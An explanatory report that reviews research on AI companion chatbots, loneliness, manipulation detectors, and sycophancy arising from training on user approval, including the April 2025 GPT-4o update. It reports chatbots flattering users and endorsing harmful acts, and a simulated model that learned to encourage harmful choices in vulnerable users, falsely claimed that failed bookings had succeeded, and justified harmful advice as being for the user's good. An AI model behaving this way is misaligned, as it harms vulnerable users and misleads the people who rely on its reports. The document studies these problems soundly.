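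The messages themselves could also cause harm, even if they don't increase use. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) argues that a chatbot's simulated distress triggers the impulse to look after someone. It predicts that people who feel responsible for a chatbot will put less care into their human relationships. Guilt had no measurable role in the farewell experiments, but participants had met the chatbot only 15 minutes earlier, too recently for most people to feel guilty about leaving. One of Chen and Hiniker's participants, who had been with her companion for over a year, described swearing repeatedly that she loved him because he kept asking and would not believe her. The prediction is plausible for users like her, but nobody has tested it yet.

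### Tools that warn users

Several research groups have built software that monitors a conversation and warns the user about manipulation. Most proposed American laws on chatbots would require only a less specific warning, a reminder that the chatbot is not human. Michal Luria told Karpas that nearly all users know they are talking to a chatbot, and that knowing this does not change how their brains respond.

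The best evidence so far comes from *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, 2026), a study in which 150 people planned a trip and researched a presentation with a chatbot that used dark patterns, such as flattery and favouring particular brands. Without warnings, people followed 71.7% of the recommendations intended to steer them. When a cartoon dog on the screen warned them as each dark pattern appeared, they followed 53.7%. Neither briefing people beforehand nor making them type a response to each warning had a clear effect. Four-fifths of participants never flagged a manipulative message themselves, so the warnings seem to have changed what people did without making them better at spotting manipulation. The groups were small, and none of the participants was attached to the chatbot.

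Accuracy is a bigger problem for companion apps. Ben-Zion, Raffelhüschen and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Preventing Harmful Behaviors in AI Companions*, tested a supervising model called SHIELD on 498 invented exchanges. It caught 59% of the replies that a researcher with experience as a psychotherapist had judged inappropriate, and wrongly flagged 5% of the others. Suppose that 60 of 1,000 conversations end with a manipulative goodbye and SHIELD checks each ending once. It would catch about 36, miss 24 and raise about 48 false alarms. More than half of its warnings would be wrong, and people soon learn to ignore warnings that are wrong so often.

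Liao and colleagues trained a detector on the failures of AI companions. It scored 68 out of 100 on a measure that penalises both misses and false alarms, compared with 37 for a general safety filter. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) describes an interface that highlights the manipulative words, names the tactic and suggests a hidden incentive that might be behind it. This is close to the level of detail that Susser and colleagues thought a warning needs.

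A company could also run a detector inside its own app and replace manipulative replies before users saw them. A false alarm would do little harm, since the user would only get a plainer goodbye. But the company would lose any revenue the manipulative replies brought in.

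## What weeks of companionship with a chatbot do to wellbeing

The farewell experiments recorded people's reactions over a few minutes. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) followed people for a month. The researchers, from the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, randomly varied how strongly they steered a chatbot towards building a bond with its users. They then measured how users felt about the chatbot and whether their wellbeing changed.

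### A dial for relationship-seeking

A relationship-seeking chatbot claims to have feelings and life experiences, shares details about itself and shows a personal interest in the user. Developers can produce this behaviour with written instructions, but these give only rough control, and users can often undo them by asking the chatbot to talk differently. Kirk and colleagues instead used a steering vector, which adjusts the model's internal activity by degrees.

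A language model turns text into long lists of numbers and passes them through many layers of calculation before it produces the next word. A steering vector is another list of numbers, which researchers add at one of these layers:

steered activity = normal activity + λ × steering vector

λ (lambda) is the dial's setting. At zero the model behaves as usual, a positive setting makes it more relationship-seeking, and a negative one makes it colder and more formal. To find the vector, the researchers collected about 16,000 pairs of replies, one relationship-seeking and one relationship-avoiding. A training program then adjusted the vector until adding it made the relationship-seeking replies more likely and subtracting it made them less likely.

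The researchers applied the vector to Llama-3.1-70B, a model from Meta, and simulated users who asked it to change its manner. Its relationship-seeking score moved by less than a quarter of a point on a ten-point scale, compared with about four points for models that relied on written instructions. But turning up the vector also raised the model's sycophancy score, from 37% to 89% across a range slightly wider than the one used in the trial. The trial therefore can't fully separate the effects of warmth from those of flattery.

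In the main trial, 2,028 UK adults signed up to talk to the chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks, and 1,820 reached the last session. The researchers randomly assigned them to one of five settings, from −1 to +1. They also randomised whether people discussed personal and emotional topics or UK policy, and whether the chatbot remembered earlier conversations. Another 1,506 people had a single session, and about 87% of them answered a follow-up survey about a month later. Both groups came from the same pool of volunteers, but the researchers did not randomly assign people to one study or the other, so comparisons between the two are weaker evidence.

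### First impressions overstate long-term approval

The table compares people who used a relationship-seeking version of the chatbot (a positive setting) with those who used a relationship-avoiding one (a negative setting). All ratings are on scales from 0 to 100.

| Rating | Difference with relationship-seeking versions |
|---|---|
| Engaging | +7.4 |
| Likeable | +5.4 |
| Helpful | No clear difference |
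| Felt understood by the chatbot | +10.3 |
| Sad that the week's conversations had ended | +6.0 |
| Saw the chatbot as more of a friend than a tool | +14.5 |
| Likely to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 |

The 7.4-point advantage in engagement is an average over the month. It was about 11 points in the first session but had shrunk by 62%, to about 4, by the twentieth and last. Engagement ratings fell by 0.17 points per session for the relationship-seeking versions and rose by 0.19 for the relationship-avoiding ones. Ratings of helpfulness barely changed.

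The ratings that developers use in training usually come from brief exchanges. Kirk and colleagues conclude that such ratings systematically overestimate how much people will approve of relationship-seeking behaviour in the long run. A company comparing two versions would find the relationship-seeking one's advantage nearly three times as large after one conversation as after a month. But the relationship-seeking versions were still slightly more engaging at the end, so a company that cared only about engagement would have chosen them even if it had waited.

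Engagement, attachment and demand for future companionship all peaked at a relationship-seeking setting of +0.5 and were lower at +1, perhaps because people found the strongest displays of emotion off-putting in a machine. Kirk and colleagues also tested 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and found that relationship-seeking had increased by almost one point a year on a ten-point scale. The typical 2025 model matched a setting of about +0.3, which is closer to +0.5 than to any other setting in the trial. Users of ordinary chatbots, not just companion apps, can therefore encounter close to the level of relationship-seeking that produced the most attachment.

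### Liking, wanting and dependence

Addiction researchers distinguish liking something, which means enjoying it, from wanting it, which means feeling driven to seek it out. The two usually go together, but a smoker can crave cigarettes that no longer give much pleasure. Kirk and colleagues found signs of a milder gap between liking and wanting. Over the weeks, people found the relationship-seeking versions of the chatbot less engaging but felt sadder that their conversations had ended. This sadness grew with every version, but slightly faster with the relationship-seeking ones. People also felt less understood over time.

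At the end of the study, participants could spend extra time saying goodbye to the chatbot, and 44% did. The odds of saying goodbye were about twice as high after a month as after a single session. But people with relationship-seeking versions were not clearly more likely to say goodbye than those with relationship-avoiding ones.

Liking and wanting both grew in 45% of participants and both declined in 18%. Another 14% liked the chatbot more without wanting it more. The remaining 23% wanted it more but liked it less, which the researchers treat as a possible sign of developing dependency.

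The relationship-seeking version of the chatbot made this pattern more common than the relationship-avoiding one did, with about one additional case for every 23 people (4.3 percentage points). When people also discussed emotional topics, the increase was about one in 11 (9 percentage points). Real companion apps usually combine relationship-seeking with emotional conversation.

Epidemiologists call this figure the "number needed to harm", but the harm here combines trends in questionnaire answers. The trial measured wanting by how far people agreed that they felt sad the week's conversations were over, and most of the increase came in the final week, when they were about to lose the chatbot. Someone can be sorry that a television series is ending without being dependent on it, even if the last few episodes were dull. Emotional dependence involves distress without the chatbot or neglect of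 other support, and the trial offers only weak evidence of distress and none of neglect. Kirk and colleagues suggest that the bigger risk for most people may be that chatbots crowd out healthier activities.

Conversations from real companion apps also suggest that reliance is much more common than visible harm. For *From Reliance to Overreliance*, Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2026) studied 114 chat histories that 110 adults donated from Character.AI and Replika, leaving out those that were only role-play. They looked for behaviours linked to overreliance, such as repeatedly seeking support or deferring to the chatbot's judgement. At least one appeared in 63.2% of the histories, but in only 9.8% of users' messages. Harm was visible in 10.5% of the histories, though a chat log would miss much of what happened offline.

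Some users do become severely distressed. Nguyen and colleagues cite research in which some users of Soulmate, a companion app, reported grief, anxiety and trouble sleeping after it closed. These users had chosen their companions, whereas participants in the UK trial were given one and talked to it for a few minutes a day.

The difference between a generic chatbot and a companion may matter less than it seems, at least for people who already have a companion. In *How AI Companionship Develops*, Hwang, Li and colleagues (2025) asked 110 companion users to talk to a generic chatbot once a week. From the third week, the users began to see the chatbot more as they saw their own companions.

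### Short-term relief without lasting benefit

The best-known evidence in favour of AI companions is De Freitas's earlier work, which found that they can reduce loneliness about as well as interacting with another person, according to the Stanford Social Innovation Review. An early essay on this research, reprinted in To Vima as *Can AI make us less lonely?*, suggested that apps differ in how well they reduce loneliness, and that some focus on being exciting without making users feel heard.

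The UK trial also found a short-term benefit. People's mood improved more during conversations with relationship-seeking versions than with relationship-avoiding ones, by 2.5 points on a 100-point scale, but the benefit faded over the month. Relationship-seeking had no discernible effect on emotional or social health, as scored from questionnaires on depression, anxiety, loneliness, wellbeing and social contact.

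The estimated difference in emotional health was 0.00 standard deviations, with a plausible range of −0.05 to 0.05. That range rules out an average shift of 0.1, the size that added about 112,000 cases among 10 million users in the earlier illustrative calculation. However, the trial compared chatbots with other chatbots, so it could not detect a benefit or harm from daily use that was the same for all of them.

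The choice of topic had a small effect. After four weeks, people who had discussed emotional topics scored 0.06 standard deviations lower on emotional health than people who had discussed policy. The emotional group scored about the same as people who had had only one session, while the policy group scored higher. Kirk and colleagues suggest that emotional conversations may have kept people from a benefit that other conversations could have given them, rather than harming them directly. This explanation is tentative because it depends on the non-random comparison between the two studies. It also applies to a general-purpose model without Therabot's clinical training or supervision.

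The word-game trial described earlier, which had 183 participants and lasted three weeks, did include people who used no companion. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* reports that the companion had no overall effect on loneliness, social health or relationships, though a trial of that size could easily miss a small effect in either direction. People who were keener to connect socially tended to see the chatbot as more human, and people who saw it as more human reported that it had affected their relationships more.

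These results are compatible with the research on short-term relief, because a conversation can make someone feel less lonely that evening without changing how lonely they are a month later. A company that measured benefits only straight after each chat would find the relief but not learn whether it lasted.

### What researchers assigned and what users chose

A trial by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI is often cited as evidence that heavy chatbot use makes people lonelier. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, asked people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. OpenAI's companion paper, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025), reports that 981 of the 2,539 people recruited completed the study.

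The researchers randomly assigned people to use text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice, and to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or whatever they chose. They did not assign how long people used the chatbot beyond the daily minimum.

| What varied | Who decided | What the researchers found |
|---|---|---|
| Text or voice | Researchers, at random | People spent 6.2 minutes a day with the engaging voice, 5.6 with the neutral voice and 4.4 with text |
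| Topic | Researchers, at random | People spent 6.0 minutes a day when free to choose, 5.1 on personal topics and 4.9 on impersonal ones |
| Time spent | Participants | Longer use went with more loneliness, emotional dependence and problematic use, and less socialising |
| Trust in the chatbot | Participants | More trust went with more emotional dependence and problematic use |

On average, participants became slightly less lonely over the four weeks but also socialised slightly less. Everyone used ChatGPT, so holidays or the time of year could explain both changes, as Fang and colleagues acknowledge. Emotional dependence was low for most people, averaging 1.45 on a scale from 1 to 5 after the first week.

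The team's accounts differ on whether the assigned conditions affected wellbeing. The March 2025 paper reports that people with voice versions were slightly less lonely and less dependent than people with text at the same level of daily use. But a different abstract on the Media Lab's website, for *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, reports that the conditions had no significant effects.

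The second account is safer to rely on. Voice made people talk for longer, so comparing voice and text users who talked for equal times undoes some of the randomisation. A text user who spends six minutes a day with the chatbot is keener than average for that group, whereas six minutes is typical with the engaging voice. These users may therefore differ in loneliness for reasons unrelated to voice.

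The link between heavy use and poor outcomes could also be a selection effect, because lonelier people may choose to talk for longer. In the trial, participants randomly assigned the engaging voice used the chatbot for nearly two minutes a day more than those assigned text. If extra minutes were harmful in themselves, the voice group should have fared worse, but the analysis described later detected no such difference. This is a weak test, because two minutes may be too few to matter and the voice might have had benefits that offset the harm.

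OpenAI's analysis of ordinary ChatGPT use gives a better idea of how emotional use is distributed. Phang and colleagues used automated classifiers to look for emotional content in over 3 million conversations, without anyone reading them, and collected 4,076 survey responses. They also looked closely at about 6,000 heavy users of ChatGPT's voice mode, most of whom rarely or never showed most signs of emotional use, such as seeking support or expressing affection. These signs appeared regularly only in the top tenth of the group, and for a few people they appeared in more than half of conversations. An average across all users could therefore look reassuring even if this small group was doing badly.

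Comparing the two studies also shows how usage data alone can mislead, since here they could suggest that voice makes people emotional. In ordinary use, most of the emotional signs appeared three to ten times as often in voice conversations as in text. But when the researchers assigned people to voice or text at random, text conversations were more emotional. Most likely, people who can choose use voice when they want a more personal conversation.

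The logs are weak evidence on wellbeing for the same reason. Over three months, emotional use of the chatbot increased among a small group of heavy users, but Phang and colleagues could not tell whether the chatbot itself or events in the users' lives caused the increase.

### Confiding in a chatbot

Confiding in someone usually brings the two people closer, and people who do it tend to have better wellbeing. This may differ with chatbots. *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025; published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in August 2026) surveyed 1,131 American adults who used Character.AI.

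People who used chatbots more intensively generally reported higher wellbeing. But those who used them mainly for companionship reported lower wellbeing, especially if they disclosed a lot about themselves. People with fewer close friends and relatives were more likely to use chatbots for companionship, and there was no sign that doing so made up for the lack of human support.

The finding on disclosure is less secure than the finding on companionship. It appeared when the researchers identified companionship users by their stated main reason for using chatbots, but not when they went by participants' descriptions of their chatbots. Only 11.8% of participants, about 133 people, gave companionship as their main reason, while 51% described their chatbots with words such as "friend" or "partner".

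Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* presents the research as a warning that companions could make things worse. The research surveyed people at only one point in time, so it cannot show this, and Zhang and colleagues accept that people with low wellbeing may be more likely to seek companionship from a chatbot and confide in it. The chat histories that 237 participants shared provide some support for that explanation. Of the conversations with high self-disclosure, 61% involved emotional distress, 18% suicidal thoughts and 17.5% substance use. People with such problems would probably report low wellbeing whether or not they had told a chatbot.

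The researchers also suspect that confiding in a chatbot helps less because it has no real experiences to share in return. In the UK trial, the relationship-seeking versions claimed to have experiences and disclosed things about themselves. Users felt more understood, but their emotional and social health was no better.

That trial also provides some randomised evidence on confiding. People assigned to emotional topics felt more comfortable sharing personal thoughts than people assigned to policy, and the gap grew from about 4 points in the first week to 9 in the fourth. By the end, the emotional-topics group's emotional health was 0.06 standard deviations lower than the policy group's. If confiding caused that difference, its average effect over a month was small, although the topics differed in other ways too. The effect could be much larger for people in crisis, whom a general-population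 trial would probably not include.

### Do lonely people turn to chatbots, or do chatbots make people lonely?

Following the same people over time can show whether a change in chatbot use tends to come before or after a change in loneliness. *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* (Folk and Dunn, 2026) surveyed more than 2,000 adults in the United Kingdom, the United States, Canada and Australia up to four times over a year. At each survey, 26% to 30% had recently used chatbots socially, for instance for conversation or advice on life decisions, according to *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* (Hedrih, 2026).

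When people felt more emotionally isolated, they tended to use chatbots more four months later, and when their use increased, they tended to feel more isolated at the next survey. This suggests that loneliness and chatbot use reinforce each other. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*, Dunn calls the first finding intuitive and the second more surprising.

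It is also less certain that chatbot use makes people lonelier than that lonely people turn to chatbots, because the first finding depends on a single question about emotional isolation. When Folk and Dunn used a broader and more stable measure of social connection, people who felt less connected still went on to use chatbots more, but greater use no longer predicted feeling less connected. They describe the analysis as exploratory. On this evidence, it is fairly likely that lonely people turn to chatbots, and possible that chatbots then make some of them lonelier.

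Chatbots could plausibly lower wellbeing by replacing time with people. In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and surveyed 439 of them again about a year later. Intensive users tended to remain so. People who were more engaged with chatbots at the second survey spent less time with others in person, and those who spent less time with others had lower wellbeing. Initial chatbot use did not directly predict later wellbeing.

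The size of this indirect link can be estimated by multiplying its two parts. A user whose interaction with chatbots was one standard deviation more intensive than average spent 0.17 standard deviations less time with people, and each standard deviation of time with people went with about 0.14 standard deviations of wellbeing:

−0.17 × 0.14 ≈ −0.02

This difference is very small. The direction of cause and effect is also uncertain, because the researchers measured chatbot use, time with people and wellbeing in the same follow-up survey. Someone who had moved to a new city might see fewer people, feel worse and use a chatbot more, all because of the move.

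Evidence from social media is similarly mixed. *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions* (2026) found that users' posts focused more on relationships and expressed grief more openly, but also contained more language about loneliness, depression and suicidal thoughts.

Randomly assigning people to give up AI is a stronger test. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), 625 regular ChatGPT users agreed to give up AI assistants for either 14 days or one day. A browser extension blocked 36 web addresses for AI services, and the researchers checked participants' ChatGPT accounts for new messages.

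Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the 14-day group than in the one-day group. People in the 14-day group also met more people in person and felt better supported. Their mood and broader wellbeing did not clearly change. Two weeks after the study, the 14-day group was still less lonely than the one-day group, though only 442 people answered the follow-up survey.

This result is striking because few of the participants used ChatGPT as a companion. About 84% used it most often for productivity, and only 3% of the conversations they shared concerned relationships or personal reflection. Some said that without AI they had asked relatives for recipes or discussed ideas with colleagues. Small exchanges like these keep people in touch, and a chatbot can replace them without acting as a companion.

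The trial has weaknesses. Participants knew which group they were in, and those who gave up AI for two weeks could earn $80, compared with $5.71 for one day. About 14% of the 14-day group dropped out before the final survey, compared with 26% of the one-day group. Zhao and colleagues got similar results when they adjusted for dropout, but no adjustment can account for everything that makes people leave a study.

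The trial also gives little support to the idea that harm rises steadily with daily use. People who had spent more time with AI each day did not benefit more from giving it up, but people who had held a ChatGPT account for longer did, perhaps because they had lost the habit of asking other people. If so, designing chatbots to suggest, when it makes sense, that users ask someone they know would reduce loneliness more than limiting the length of chats.

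## The flattering ChatGPT update and training for user approval

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. Three days later it began withdrawing the update because the chatbot had started to flatter people excessively. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

When a user asked, as a joke, whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, ChatGPT replied that it had potential, according to *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025). *The User Is Always… a Genius!* describes a more serious case, in which a user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations celebrating hunger and dizziness, and ChatGPT wrote them. Tessa, the eating disorder chatbot, gave dangerous advice because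 it did not adjust to the person asking, whereas GPT-4o adjusted so much that it told the person what they wanted to hear.

### What changed in training, and which tests missed it

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company trains its models with several reward signals at once. These signals include whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it.

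The April update added a signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. It also included changes to the chatbot's memory and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

The company had several chances to notice before the release.

| Check | Result |
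|---|---|
| Automated tests of ability and behaviour | Generally good |
| Trial with a small number of users | Users liked the new version |
| Hands-on testing by staff | Some testers said it felt slightly off |
| Specific test for sycophancy | Not part of the release process |

The trial with users could hardly have caught the problem, because it measured approval, and the update had just trained the model to gain approval. The trial also relied on early reactions, and people like a warm chatbot more at first than they do after a month.

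OpenAI says its testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy during hands-on testing, but employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a chat channel to discuss it. In both accounts, the company trusted the favourable numbers over its testers' unease. Anthropic, a rival company, had developed a test for sycophancy in 2022.

Late on Sunday 27 April, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions given to the model before each conversation, to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, a process that took about 24 hours. The restored version, from late March, was probably still sycophantic, though less severely, because OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had complained that the last couple of updates were too sycophantic. OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests and to allow concerns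 about a model's behaviour to block a release even when users seemed happy. Neither of OpenAI's accounts includes measurements of the update's effects on health.

### How ratings turn into flattery

OpenAI could have produced a flattering chatbot without anyone there intending to. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) explains mathematically how a slight bias in people's ratings can become a strong tendency in a model.

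Suppose a user believes, wrongly, that antibiotics cure colds. Before training on ratings, the model agrees in 20% of its replies and corrects the user in the other 80%. Raters then compare pairs of replies, and prefer the one that agrees 60% of the time. A second program, the reward model, learns to predict these choices and gives each reply a score. Under the usual formula, the agreeing reply scores higher by

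gap = ln(0.6 ÷ 0.4) ≈ 0.41.

Training then multiplies the odds of an agreeing reply by e^(β × gap), where β is how strongly it pushes the model towards high scores.

| Training pressure (β) | Replies that agree with the false belief |
|---|---|
| 0 | 20% |
| 1 | 27% |
| 5 | 65% |
| 10 | 94% |

Raters who lean only slightly towards agreement can therefore produce a model that nearly always agrees. The example is simplified, since it gives all agreeing replies one score and all corrections another. Shapira and colleagues prove that, in general, training increases sycophancy if agreeing replies are overrepresented among the highest-scoring replies. In their experiments, score gaps between agreeing replies and corrections were common and shifted the model's behaviour in every set-up they tried. A model that almost never agreed with the false belief before training would be much safer, because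 training would have little agreement to amplify.

### When 2% of users reward harmful replies

A model trained for user approval can learn to endorse bad decisions for the users who want this, if it can tell them apart from the majority who don't. In a hypothetical case, people ask a chatbot whether to stop taking a prescribed medicine because they feel better. An honest reply advises them to speak to their doctor first, and a validating one congratulates them on trusting their instincts. The table shows how often each reply gets a thumbs-up in this example.

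| Reply | 98% of users | 2% of users |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | 80% | 30% |
| Validating | 40% | 90% |

A chatbot that is honest with everyone gets a thumbs-up from 0.98 × 80% + 0.02 × 30% = 79.0% of users. One that validates everyone gets 41.0%. But one that validates only the 2% gets

0.98 × 80% + 0.02 × 90% = 80.2%,

so training for thumbs-ups favours it.

The model can do this without a concept of vulnerability. If people in the 2% tend to mention that they have nobody else to ask, validation will earn more approval after such remarks, and training will reinforce it in those cases. With these numbers, validating a user raises expected approval whenever the chance that they belong to the 2% is above 40%, so training can favour validation even when the user probably doesn't belong to that group.

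A test that measures averages would barely show the change. In 1,000 typical conversations, 20 (2%) would contain a harmful reply, and a test that left out the personal remarks might miss all of them. A trial with users would show an improvement of 1.2 percentage points. The same 2% share of 500 million users would be 10 million people.

Williams, Carroll and colleagues produced this result in simulation months before the April update, in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024). They trained a small Meta model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on feedback from users played by other language models. In therapy-style conversations, the simulated users wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs. Most rated sound advice highly, but some gave high ratings to encouragement instead. Even when only 2% of users rewarded encouragement, the model learned to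 encourage them while still giving the rest sound advice.

The researchers had written signs of gullibility or dependence into the exploitable users' backgrounds, which made these users easier to spot, but the model still learned to target them when the backgrounds didn't say they were gullible. The model trained with 2% exploitable users scored the same as before on standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language.

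The obvious remedies worked poorly. Mixing in safety training, even as three-quarters of the data, did little to reduce the harmful replies, though it improved the model's scores on the standard tests. Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data helped more, but sometimes led to subtler manipulation. In one scenario, a booking assistant had learned to claim that failed bookings had gone through. With the filter, it stopped lying but learned to talk people out of booking.

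When the researchers let the trained model write out its reasoning before replying, it nearly always justified harmful advice as being for the user's own good. Such reasoning may not reflect how a model reaches its answer, but the finding suggests that asking a chatbot why it said something is a poor way to look for manipulation.

### Training on feedback from real users

Simulated users are a weak guide to what real users reward. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta trained versions of its chatbot to earn more heart emojis, which people gave to about one reply in a thousand. The researchers kept separate rewards for helpfulness and safety, and gave the hearts either a small weight or three times that weight. They randomly assigned real users to one of these versions or to one trained without the hearts.

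Hearts rose by 9.7% with the small weight and by 28% with the large one. Both versions scored lower for helpfulness and safety, and helpfulness fell further with the large weight. The chatbot's tone also became bubblier. When the researchers trained it too strongly to earn hearts, it kept ending replies with "Bye! Sending Love!", apparently because people often give a heart as they finish a pleasant conversation. The program that predicted hearts also sometimes gave proper refusals lower scores, since people rarely reward a chatbot for refusing.

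*CharacterFlywheel* (2026), which describes improving a chatbot already in public use, reports a similar problem with the thumbs-up button. Users tended to press it at the end of a conversation, when pleasantries are common, so training on those ratings reproduced sycophancy. The developers judged such signals unsuitable for training the model directly and used them only to help rank candidate replies.

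Ranking replies and choosing the highest-scoring one has a milder effect, but Shapira and colleagues show that it also amplifies whatever the scores favour. In the antibiotics example, if every agreeing reply scored slightly above every correction, picking the best of four replies would raise agreement from 20% to 59%.

These studies confirm that training on approval from real users can make a chatbot more flattering, and that developers can limit this by giving approval less weight. The evidence that training teaches a model to single out vulnerable people still comes from simulations. A company could check for this behaviour in its own data by comparing replies to users who seem isolated or dependent with replies to other users.

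### What flattering advice does to people

The April update was extreme, but ordinary models flatter users too. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (*Science*, 2026), Cheng, Lee and colleagues tested 11 models on requests for personal advice. The models endorsed what users had done or planned to do 49% more often than people did.

The researchers also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had judged every one of these posters to be at fault. On average, the models sided with the poster in 51% of cases. The third set contained 6,560 statements about harmful acts, such as forging a supervisor's signature, and the models endorsed 47% of them.

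That last figure excludes replies that took no clear position. The typical model took a clear position on only 1,432 of the statements, so it openly endorsed roughly one in ten of the whole set. Strangers on Reddit may also judge people more severely than a friend would, but Cheng and colleagues found similar results with paid online raters.

They then ran three experiments with 2,405 American adults. In two, people imagined themselves in a quarrel from the forum and read one reply. In the third, they discussed a conflict of their own with a chatbot over eight exchanges. The table compares people who got flattering replies with those who got disapproving ones.

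| Experiment | Belief that they were right | Willingness to repair the relationship |
|---|---|---|
| Imagined quarrel, with a warm or neutral tone (804 people) | 62% higher | 28% lower |
| Imagined quarrel, with a reply said to be from a person or an AI (801 people) | 43% higher | 21% lower |
| Their own conflict, in a live chat (800 people) | 25% higher | 10% lower |

Repairing the relationship meant apologising, trying to improve the situation or changing one's own behaviour. In letters that participants drafted to the other person, 75% of those who had read a disapproving reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read a flattering one. This may be partly because the flattering replies were less likely to mention the other person's point of view.

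People nevertheless rated the flattering replies 9% to 15% higher for quality. They trusted the flattering chatbot more and were 13% more inclined to use it again. They also seem to have mistaken its agreement for impartial judgement. Many described it as "fair" or "honest", and those who thought their chatbot more objective were more strongly affected.

The models' wording makes this mistake easy, because they seldom told users outright that they were right (Stanford University, 2026). One user asked whether it had been wrong to pretend to be unemployed for two years to a girlfriend. The model replied that this was unconventional but seemed to come from a genuine wish to understand the relationship. This fits Susser and colleagues' account, in which manipulation is marked by influence that people can't easily detect. Telling participants that a reply came from an AI lowered their trust in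 it but did not make it less persuasive.

The experiments compared flattery with criticism, so some of the difference they found may come from the criticism. In the live chats, the researchers instructed the disapproving chatbot to treat whatever the user had done as unreasonable and morally unacceptable. They did not include a neutral version because people tended to read neutral replies as agreement. The live chats were also about ambiguous conflicts, so some participants may have had nothing to apologise for. The researchers measured intentions straight after one conversation, so it is unknown how many friendships or marriages suffer, or whether anyone's health does.

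### The end of GPT-4o

In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, which was less validating. Users protested within hours, and within days the company restored GPT-4o for paying customers. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 posts from the protest on X. About 27% expressed attachment to the model as a companion, and 13% described depending on it for work. One student told Altman that GPT-5 was "wearing the skin of my dead friend". Many users objected more to having no choice than to the new model.

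The posts came from only 381 accounts, and people who post under a campaign's hashtag are hardly typical, so the study can't show how common such grief was. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) sorted a much larger set of about 57,000 posts. Around 30% concerned people's experiences with GPT-4o or their views of OpenAI's conduct, and about 10% concerned users' rights and AI governance.

OpenAI permanently removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, about two weeks after announcing the date. By then, lawsuits over users' deaths also involved the model. OpenAI (2026) said that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. That is about 100,000 people, based on the estimate of 100 million daily users in Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*. The number could be several times higher, since ChatGPT had 800 million weekly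 users by late 2025. Software developers could still use the model, and some users tried to build their own copies.

Stephanie Johnson, a clinical psychologist, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that some of these users might grieve as they would for a friend. She also thought that a friendly chatbot could help socially ostracised or neurodivergent people practise social skills. Removing a flattering model may therefore protect some users and hurt others, at least for a while, and it is likely to do both to the users most attached to it.

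### Reducing flattery without losing warmth

Shaoshuai Meng, a scientist at Peking University, raised a broader form of this concern in a letter to *Science*, arguing that reducing sycophancy could also reduce the empathy and ease of use that attract people to chatbots (quoted in Simanaitis, 2026, *Consequences of A.I. Sycophancy*). Meng added that people flatter each other too, so the study's human comparison may have been too strict.

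Cheng and colleagues replied that no single comparison is right, because people use the same chatbot as an adviser, an editor and a neutral judge. When they tested empathy experimentally, making the replies warm and friendly without changing their content had no detectable effect on whether people thought they were in the right or wanted to make amends. The harm came from the endorsement. A chatbot could tell the man with the secret job that it understands why he was afraid of being loved for his money, and then tell him that his girlfriend deserved the truth.

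This answers part of the objection, since it shows that a reader can get warmth without flattery, but not that developers can easily train a model to provide it. When Kirk and colleagues increased their chatbot's relationship-seeking, its sycophancy score also rose steeply. People also sometimes need endorsement. A chatbot that has learned to find fault does not help someone who has just left a violent partner and doubts the decision.

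Shapira and colleagues propose correcting the reward by subtracting just enough from the scores of replies that agree with the user to stop training from making sycophancy worse. In the antibiotics example, a penalty of 0.41 would keep agreement at 20% but not reduce it. A developer would also need to know when users were mistaken, because a penalty on all agreement would lower the scores of replies that agreed with users who were right.

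It is harder to say how much models have improved. The 11 models were tested between March and August 2025, according to an earlier version of the *Science* paper (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), so the rates do not describe the models in use at the end of 2026. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, psychiatrists at Stanford and Common Sense Media compared GPT-5 with GPT-4o in October 2025 and found GPT-5 better at recognising mental health problems, though it missed harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation. This is encouraging, but it does not show whether GPT-5 flatters users less.

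A single score would not establish whether a model flatters users, because tests measure different things. A model can correct every false statement about antibiotics and still tell users that they treated their sister well when they didn't. A useful test would cover both factual claims and personal conduct, and would include users who sound lonely or dependent.

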